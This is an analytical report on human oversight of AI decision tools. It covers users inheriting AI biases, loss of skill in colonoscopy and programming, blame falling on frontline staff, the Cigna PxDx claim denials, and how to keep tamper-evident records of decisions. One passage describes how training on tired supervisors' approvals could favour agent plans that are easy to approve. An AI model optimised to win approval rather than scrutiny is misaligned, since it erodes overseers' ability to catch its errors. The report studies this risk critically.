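Most experiments on explanations, warnings and first opinions last about an hour or less, but staff may use a system every day for years. Over that time, they may pick up its mistakes and repeat them even when it is switched off. They may also get worse at judging cases without it.

### Learning a system's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease to test whether people pick up an AI's errors. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite rule. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong only about the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

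In an experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI misclassified 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% for those working alone. When everyone then classified 25 more samples without AI, people who had used it still misclassified 18% of the 40%-dark samples, compared with 5% for the others. In a further experiment with 197 people, those who used the AI first had an error rate of 37% with it and 33% afterwards without it. Doing the task alone first gave no protection, as the error rate for people who started that way rose from 7% to 37% when they began using the AI.

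Participants seem to have learned a wrong rule rather than stopped paying attention. Inattention should also have caused errors on samples with 60% dark cells, which were about as hard, but people who had used the AI got only 1% to 2% of those wrong. They also applied this rule to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. In the first of these two experiments, people who had used the AI classified 58% of these samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 43% for the others. However, the unaided test came straight after the AI phase, so it is unclear how long the bias lasts.

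*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a message at the start would help. The table gives the error rates for the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read or had | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
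| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI at any point | – | 4%, then 6% |

The general warning told people that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the third experiment, it barely changed how often they followed the AI's wrong labels. Once the AI was off, people who had been warned about AI errors did 9 to 14 points better than those who hadn't in all three experiments. The difference was not statistically significant in the first or third experiment alone, but a rough combination of all three gives a difference of about 12 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 17). A warning may therefore do more to stop people learning the AI's errors than to stop them following those errors while they use it.

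Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not stop people from following its mistakes. In the first experiment, people who received no accuracy figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong labels the most.

Students and online volunteers judging cases of an invented disease have no professional knowledge to check the AI's labels against. Professionals may be better at resisting a wrong rule, but Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

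### Bias that passes from people to systems and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants said so 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these judgements classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

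The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements were inconsistent. Suppose a classifier cannot tell sad groups from happy ones, and 53% of its training labels are "sad". Answering "sad" every time matches 53% of the labels, while tossing a coin matches only 50%. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random labels with this tilt, and it answered "sad" every time. With accurate labels and the same tilt, the bias stayed at 3 points. A system trained on caseworkers' inconsistent past decisions could similarly turn a slight tendency to refuse one kind of claim into a strong one.

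New participants then judged 300 groups of faces, each time giving their own answer before they saw the network's. Their own answers were "sad" 50% of the time before they encountered the network, 51% in the first block of trials with it and 61% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no clear change. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, the share of "sad" answers reached only 55%, so the AI label contributed to the effect.

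People can learn good habits from a system in the same way. In another task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 while they worked with an accurate algorithm. When they worked with one that overestimated by 25 points, their own estimates rose by about 2 points. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the researchers measured effects of about the same size.

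Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they followed the bias through only one round and did not retrain the network on the second group's answers. An organisation would feed the bias back if it trained its next model on decisions that staff made with the current one. Training on independently checked outcomes would weaken this feedback.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

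Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months or so after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

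This observational study had no comparison group of centres without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the patients as other possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so other differences between the groups may remain.

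It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at 0.06 per examination, but the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about half.

Two other studies found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, their final rate was not clearly different from their first.

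Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. An endoscopist who is used to the AI's marks may search less carefully on a day without them, but recover after they are permanently removed.

The Norwegian results do not rule out a loss of skill, though. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI had not improved that group's detection, so those endoscopists may never have relied on it much. The measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists became worse at detecting. In the less experienced group, 17 months of extra practice could have hidden a loss.

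*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked a Japanese centre for three years with AI in half its rooms. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved. This counts against the idea that unaided detection always drops while AI is in use elsewhere. But ordinary learning over three years could again have masked a loss, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study team included developers of the system. One study has found a decline and two have found none, so a short-term drop is plausible, but a lasting loss of skill is not established.

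### Skills that people never acquire

A beginner may also fail to learn a skill because the system does the work. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software developers, who had to write two features using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

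The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. With so few participants, the true gap could be from about 4 to 30 points. The measured gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

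Developers who wrote code by hand ran into more errors and probably learned something from having to resolve them. Within the AI group, the four who handed the whole task to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. More able developers may have been more likely to ask such questions, so this difference does not prove that asking them improved learning. The developers took the quiz minutes after the task, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later.

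AI does not always hinder training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better quality measures in the later work of endoscopists who had trained with AI. The study was retrospective and covered only six people, so it is weak evidence. But the difference from the coding trial makes sense, because a trainee endoscopist still has to guide the camera and examine each marked spot, whereas a developer can accept working code without understanding it.

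### People who supervise agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent does more of a task, its supervisor gets less practice and loses track of what the agent is doing. The supervisor is then least prepared to step in when the agent fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

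Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired supervisors approve any plan that reads well, training will favour plans that are easy to approve, and supervisors will then scrutinise those plans even less.

The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. It combines tiredness during a long session with loss of skill over months, although a break could cure only the tiredness. Its evidence for the loss of skill includes programmers' self-reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays. Measurements of the same supervisors' unaided work over time would be far more convincing.

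The Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that using AI does not always erode skill, but colonoscopy is a favourable case because endoscopists still perform the whole examination. A supervisor who only approves an agent's plans may stop doing the underlying task. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts as the user tries to keep up. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

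### A baseline that moves

Any measure of influence depends on what the person would have decided without the output. If months of use change the person, that baseline changes too. The full effect of adopting a system on accuracy therefore has two parts:

total change = (accuracy with the system − unaided accuracy now) + (unaided accuracy now − unaided accuracy before adoption)

A loss of skill makes a system look more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* raises the possibility that endoscopists in such trials had already become worse at working without AI. If they had all declined by 6 points, as in Poland, the gain over their original performance would be only about 2 points. This assumption is extreme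 because many of them may have had little previous exposure to AI.

Acquired bias, by contrast, makes measured influence too low. Suppose a benefits officer would once have awarded a claimant 30 hours of care a week. After a year with a system that tends to suggest low awards, the officer's initial judgement in the same case is 22 hours. The system suggests 10, and the officer settles on 16. The weight of advice is (16 − 22) / (10 − 22) = 0.5, and the output seems to have reduced the award by 6 hours. But the award is 14 hours below what the officer would originally have given. Recording an initial judgement before showing the output does not solve this, because earlier outputs have already shaped that judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the drift appeared in the answers people gave before seeing the network's.

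The right baseline depends on what a manager needs to find out. To predict what would happen if the system failed tomorrow, the manager needs to know how well staff perform without it now, and can measure this by having them periodically work without it. To judge whether adopting the system was a good idea, the manager also needs a record of unaided decisions from before it was introduced.

Even with such a record, other changes over the same period may have affected accuracy. An office that adopts the system later can serve as a comparison. If unaided accuracy on similar cases falls from 80% to 74% in an office with the system, and from 80% to 78% in one still waiting for it, the system may account for about 4 points of the 6-point fall. An organisation that measured nothing beforehand can compare long-term users with recent recruits, but these groups will also differ in age, training and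 job experience.

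## How responsibility becomes unclear

Staff who lose skill or start repeating a system's mistakes still sign the decisions. If a decision harms someone, the person who signed it can be blamed, even though they may have had little control over the result.

Suppose a benefits officer refuses a valid claim after software gives it a low score. The software's developer, the agency that bought it, the officer's manager and the officer could each have prevented the refusal, but each has a defence that may be true. The developer chose the data and the cut-off behind the score, but can point out that it instructed users in the manual to check every case. The agency can cite the developer's accuracy tests and the officer's freedom to disagree with the score. The manager assigned 60 files a day, but can say that no rule stopped the officer from opening one. The officer can reply that the agency had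 approved the tool and that seven minutes a file left no time to look for a missing doctor's letter.

An organisation can also describe the same tool differently depending on whether it wants credit for it or protection from criticism. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support a job seeker gets. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics raised its limitations, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

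In US medicine, the parties are now openly arguing over how to divide responsibility for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has proposed separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to carry liability insurance. The AMA has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that a doctor cannot inspect a product's training data or change its threshold.

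### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can absorb blame in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame for events they barely controlled, which protects the reputations of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite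 weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Certification can assign this kind of blame in advance. Elish notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope with the sudden handover, only the pilot is at fault under the certification rules. A diagnostic tool that is tested for accuracy on its own and passes raises the same problem, because the test does not cover what happens when a tired radiologist uses it.

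Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the overdoses became public. An operator seems most likely to be blamed if they appeared to be in control and their mistake becomes public before anyone has examined the system.

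Elish selected these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often blame is misplaced. She also accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since a machine cannot answer to society for what it does. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and rarely the designer's.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment acceptable. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. PxDx uses simple matching rather than modern AI, but in both cases the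 doctor has to decide whether to sign off on the system's output.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 of them. Reviewing that many at ten minutes each would have taken about ten years of full-time work, so even a conscientious doctor could not have reviewed them properly. Whoever set the doctors' workloads had effectively decided that the files would not be read.

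Cigna kept detailed records of how quickly its medical directors worked, and each month they received a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. The letters to patients carried a doctor's signature and could state that a test was not "medically necessary". Neither the spreadsheets nor the letters show whether the doctor had formed any medical opinion.

Many people contributed to the system. A former paediatrician led the team that designed it, and a former official said that Cigna's legal department had approved it. In 2014, officials added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating that this would cause 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The doctor who later signed one of those denials probably had no part in the decision to add the test.

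The reported speed does not show how many denials were wrong, since a correct rule can produce a correct denial in a second. The number of appeals is also a poor measure of wrong denials, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In the case that opens ProPublica's article, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of a $350 blood test, and an independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

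Six patients sued Cigna. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found no genuine dispute that three of them had never had a claim go through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna often concealed the system's role, but offered no evidence, so these three could not sue over its use. People who want to challenge a system's influence may therefore depend on the organisation's own records to prove that the system was involved.

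The judge let other plaintiffs continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and noted that the judge had dismissed claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) states that by August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027 and has not yet decided whether the doctors' sign-off was lawful.

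ProPublica named individual doctors, but the plaintiffs sued the company. In this respect, the case is closer to Therac-25 than to Three Mile Island, perhaps because the internal documents showed the company's role from the start.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Police in Detroit arrested a Black man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green describes this as the first known US case of its kind. Investigators decided to act on the match, but Green cites no record of how long anyone spent checking it before the arrest.

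Representatives of the three companies behind the software blamed the police investigation. The police chief agreed, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's data showed that officers used it almost exclusively on Black suspects.

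Green argues that the chief and the vendors are more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use a poorly tested tool with low accuracy on Black faces. The 96% figure supports part of this argument but also counts against the officers. If 24 out of 25 matches are wrong, an arrest based on a match alone is indefensible, and Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. They had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The department was wrong to discipline only the two officers, because that does not change the software or the rules for its use.

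### When overriding costs more than following

People who expect blame may change their decisions to avoid it, as Kentucky's bail judges may have done. Suppose a professional thinks the chance that an output is wrong is p. Following a wrong output brings one unit of blame, and overriding a correct one brings r units. The expected blame is p for following the output and (1 − p) × r for overriding it. Someone who only wants to minimise blame therefore overrides when:

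p > r / (1 + r)

If wrongly overriding the system attracts the same blame as wrongly following it, r is 1 and the threshold for overriding is 50%, so the person does whatever seems more likely to be right. If wrongly overriding attracts three times as much blame, r is 3 and the threshold is 75%. Someone who is 60% sure that the system is wrong then expects 0.6 units of blame for following it and 1.2 for overriding it, and so follows it. In 100 such cases, this person makes 60 wrong decisions instead of 40, even without automation bias or misplaced trust in the system.

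Blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. Suppose the two mistakes attract equal blame once discovered, but people discover half of wrong overrides and only a tenth of wrongly followed outputs. The effective r is then 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the threshold rises to 83%. This could easily happen in an office that reviews every override but never samples the cases where staff agreed with the system.

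An employer can also push r below 1. The Detroit officers faced discipline for following an output. If their colleagues conclude that following a wrong match is twice as bad for them as ignoring a correct one, r is 0.5 and they will ignore any match they think is more than 33% likely to be wrong.

### What mock jurors think

Experiments with mock jurors roughly indicate the real size of r. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested legal scholars' worry that doctors would avoid useful AI advice for fear of being sued. In March 2020, US adults read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was always harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made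 the same decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. It added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US courts leave the decision to lay juries.

| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
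|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Followed advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

In 2020, participants judged a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the standard dose to be more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. By 2023, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. However, both groups of US adults and the German physicians clearly thought it was worse to reject standard advice than to follow it.

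Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the US results replicate the earlier ones. The pattern was the same, but the AI's effect was much smaller. In 2020, doctors whose dose agreed with the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than doctors who gave the same dose against its advice. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the two recruitment companies may have supplied different kinds of people.

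A crude way to estimate r is to count each point below the top rating of 7 as a unit of blame. In the 2020 ratings, when the AI gave standard advice, rejecting it drew 3.13 units of blame and following it drew 1.23, so r is about 2.5 and the threshold is 72%. The 2023 ratings by US adults give an r of 1.5 and a threshold of 59%, and those by German physicians give 1.7 and 64%. Ratings of reasonableness don't measure damages or a ruined career, but these figures suggest that an r of 3 is on the high side. The ratings also partly reflect the dose, because a doctor who rejected the standard advice both gave an unusual treatment and defied the AI.

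In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 participants to judge hypothetical malpractice cases against radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bettelheim reports that 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% did when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. For both conditions, participants sided with the patient less often if the AI had also missed the problem.

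Some of this extra blame is fair, because a careful doctor should look again after a warning. But participants heard about only one flag, and it was correct. In the NHS chest X-ray trial, most of the disputed nodule marks were false alarms, and juries don't hear about the radiologists who rightly dismiss such marks. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, so a doctor's lawyer has good reason to ask for that rate.

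The order of work also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment by Bernstein's team with 282 participants, in which a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. This fell to 52.9% when the radiologist read the scan alone first and then again with the AI. The difference is about 22 points, but could be as small as 11 or as large as 33. The experiment does not separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming a view before seeing the AI's result.

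A first reading may protect the doctor more than the patient, since recording a first opinion did not help people resist the failing AI in the heart-sound study. A hospital that introduces double reading to reduce its legal risk should check separately whether the practice reduces missed diagnoses.

None of these experiments measured how doctors behave when they fear a lawsuit. Doctors can also order another test, an option the formula leaves out. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes extra tests and referrals as a common protection against negligence claims. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, expects disagreements between doctors and AI to put patients through more follow-up scans and the anxiety that comes with them (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). A radiologist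 who is 60% sure that a mark is harmless may disagree with the AI that flagged it, yet still order a follow-up scan.

Participants in the experiments were also asked only about the doctor, so the results cannot show whether people would rather blame someone else. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Like Elish, the researchers explain this by saying that people overestimate how much control the human operator has.

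### Is a named professional still a safeguard?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as noticing a system's errors or balancing its advice against other factors. He also argues that promising oversight makes flawed tools seem safe enough to adopt, then shifts the blame for their errors from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.

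Green illustrates the second objection with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court warned about the score's possible errors and biases, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, since a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

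The court's position is more coherent than Green allows, because a score could properly influence some sentences without having influenced this one. Its weakness is that it's hard to know what the judge would have done without the score. The analysts in Anthropic's trial rarely mentioned the agent that had swayed them, so a judge who sincerely says the score made no difference may still be wrong.

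Those who defend human oversight reply that a named professional with real authority is still the best safeguard available. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA takes this view in a framework that insists doctors stay central to patient care. A professional can notice facts that the system never received, as Allegheny County's call workers did when a fault corrupted the scores they saw. Patients and claimants also have someone to question, and a court or employer has someone to hold to account.

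Green's evidence that oversight is unreliable does not refute this, because an unreliable check can still be better than none. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer corrects 20 of those errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds about 10 errors, and the total falls from 50 to about 40. At 3%, it adds about 29 errors, and the total rises to about 59. Oversight in this example helps only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than about 2% of correct outputs. Many bail judges would probably add more errors than they corrected, since most of those in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm.

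A professional reviewer is a real safeguard only with access to independent evidence, enough time to use it and no penalty for a reasonable override. The intensive-care doctors who stopped most unsafe doses had a patient's chart, a dose they had just chosen themselves and no time pressure, whereas Cigna's medical directors had a diagnosis code and about a second. Both groups were qualified doctors who formally made the decision, so a rule that requires only a qualified person's signature would treat the two arrangements as equally safe. The AMA's request for a liability shield is harder to reconcile with doctors acting as a safeguard, because a doctor who has the final say and faces no consequences has less reason to check. A shield covering only faults that a careful doctor could not have detected would avoid this problem.

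Green's second objection would still apply even if reviewers were excellent, since their presence could make an unjust or badly chosen tool easier to defend. His examples make this plausible, but they do not show how many agencies would have rejected a tool without the promise of human oversight. Some agencies might have used the same tool with no reviewer.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. A named professional could still sign each case, but the agency's leaders would answer for the working conditions they set. The role of Cigna's legal department suggests that private approval inside an organisation would not be enough. Green would also require agencies to publish their evidence and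 win public approval before they use the tool.

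## What to record about each decision, and what the law requires

To find out how far a system influenced a decision, an auditor has to estimate what the person would have decided without the output. A record can help by including the person's view from just before the output appeared, and enough detail about the case for somebody else to judge it later without the output.

### One complete record

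Suppose a council uses a system called CareScore to help its officers decide how many hours of home care each claimant gets. The table gives a full record for one fictional claim. The last column compares that record with a typical AI log. According to the conference paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a typical log covers system events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors.

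| Field | Entry | In a typical AI log? |
|---|---|---|
| Case and officer | Claim 4417, officer 23 (both coded) | Case only |
| Times | File opened 10:02, output shown 10:19, decision signed 10:31 | Time of the output |
| System version | CareScore 3.2, with its settings and the instructions to its language model | Yes |
| Inputs | Claim form and two medical letters. A physiotherapist's letter arrived that morning, too late for CareScore | Yes, but not the late letter |
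| Exact output | "14 hours a week", a half-page summary and a draft award letter | Yes |
| Display | The number in large type above the summary, and 14 hours already filled in on the draft letter | No |
| What the officer opened | The claim form, one medical letter, and the summary for four minutes | No |
| Initial judgement | 24 hours, entered at 10:18 | No |
| Final decision | 18 hours | Usually in another database |
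| Edits to the draft | 14 changed to 18 and one sentence added, with both versions stored | No |
| Reason | "Hospital letter says she washes and dresses alone. Added time for meals." | No |
| Later outcome | On appeal, a reviewer read the physiotherapist's letter and awarded 25 hours | Usually in another database |

The officer first thought that the claimant needed 24 hours, saw a suggestion of 14 and awarded 18. The officer therefore moved six hours of the ten-hour gap towards the suggestion, a weight of advice of 0.6. This is good evidence that the output lowered the award, though the officer might have reduced the 24 hours on a second look anyway.

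The other entries narrow down what could have happened. If the officer had signed before opening the summary, its text could not have affected the award, although a score in the queue still could have. The inputs and the list of opened documents show that neither CareScore nor the officer had taken account of the physiotherapist's letter. The two versions of the award letter show which of the system's sentences went out under the officer's name. The four minutes are harder to interpret, because a document can be open without being read.

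The council has to store the output word for word because a language model may answer the same question differently later, as ChatGPT did for Goh's team. If the council keeps the inputs, wording and display, it can also give the same claim to a second officer months later with the output hidden. One comparison means little because officers differ, but the council can average the second officers' decisions over several hundred claims to estimate what staff would decide without seeing the output.

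The initial judgement takes the most time to record. The officer in the example spent 16 minutes on the file before seeing the output, and doing this for every claim would use up much of the time the summary is supposed to save. The software could instead ask for an initial judgement on one claim in ten, chosen at random, and hide the output until the officer has entered it. The choice has to be random because officers might pick easy claims. Even then, officers may read these files more carefully than the others, so the sample could understate the system's usual influence.

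### The human side of the log

Typical logs omit so much about the officer because engineers design them to trace software faults. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for developers, recommends logging each output with information about how the system produced it, and keeping identifiers for the data and the training run. With such a log, the council could trace a bad suggestion to the input that caused it, or notice that CareScore's suggestions had drifted downwards over a year, but it could not tell whether officers' awards had drifted with them.

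*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these logs are insufficient for high-risk work, because many failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what. It proposes recording when authority passes between person and system, whether the system's actual role matches its declared one, when a person reviews its work, and who owns the final decision. These fields would help assign responsibility, but they would not show what officer 23 would have decided alone, so an auditor would still need the officer's initial judgement.

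Some of the fields missing from CareScore's log, such as the award and the appeal, are already in the council's case database, and a shared case number would connect the two. Contracts can be a bigger obstacle than technology. Flux Point Studios, a software company, points out that a system often outlasts the contract for the service that hosts it. A council that leaves all logging to its supplier could lose its records when the contract ends.

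### Reasons for agreeing

Many systems let an officer accept an output with one click but require a written explanation for an override. If an officer has seven minutes per file and the explanation takes three, overriding takes almost half the available time. An officer who has only slight doubts about an output may accept it rather than write the explanation.

It is unclear how strongly this deters people. Allegheny County's call workers overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But managers can add to the pressure. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European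 Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions.

Requiring reasons only for overrides also leaves the auditor with no explanations for the decisions in which over-reliance occurs. A fairer rule would require a reason for a random share of all decisions, whether or not they match the output. Suppose an officer decides 60 files a day and overrides the output on six. If the software requires a reason for a random one in six files, the officer writes about ten a day, nine for agreements and one for an override. Overriding then takes no more time than agreeing. Collecting many explanations of overrides takes longer under this rule, but an auditor can wait for them.

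The wording of the question matters too, because "Why do you agree?" invites people to repeat the output's argument, as many of Anthropic's analysts did. "Which document in the file supports this award, and what does it show?" is harder to answer without opening the file. The officer in the example cited the hospital letter, so the auditor can check whether it supports the point and whether the officer had opened it.

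### How tamper-evident storage works

The organisation that keeps these records may later be accused of something the records would help to prove, so an auditor needs to know that nobody has changed them. A common way to check this is with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and changing even one character produces a completely different one.

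1. When the officer enters the initial judgement, the software calculates a code from that entry.
2. When the next entry arrives, the software joins it to the previous code and calculates a new code from both.
3. The software repeats this for every further entry, so each code depends on everything before it.
4. Every evening, the council sends the latest code to an outside body, such as a time-stamping service.

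Written as a formula:

new code = hash(new entry + previous code)

Suppose a manager later changes the initial judgement from 24 hours to 18 to hide the system's influence. This changes the code for that entry and every later code, so the last one no longer matches the copy held outside. Without the fourth step, someone who controls the whole log could make the change and recalculate all the codes without being detected.

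The method proves only that an entry has not changed since the council sent out the code. The entry could still have been false when it was made, or the software could have failed to record everything it should have. If the officer saw the output on a colleague's screen before entering 24 hours, the chain of codes will not show it.

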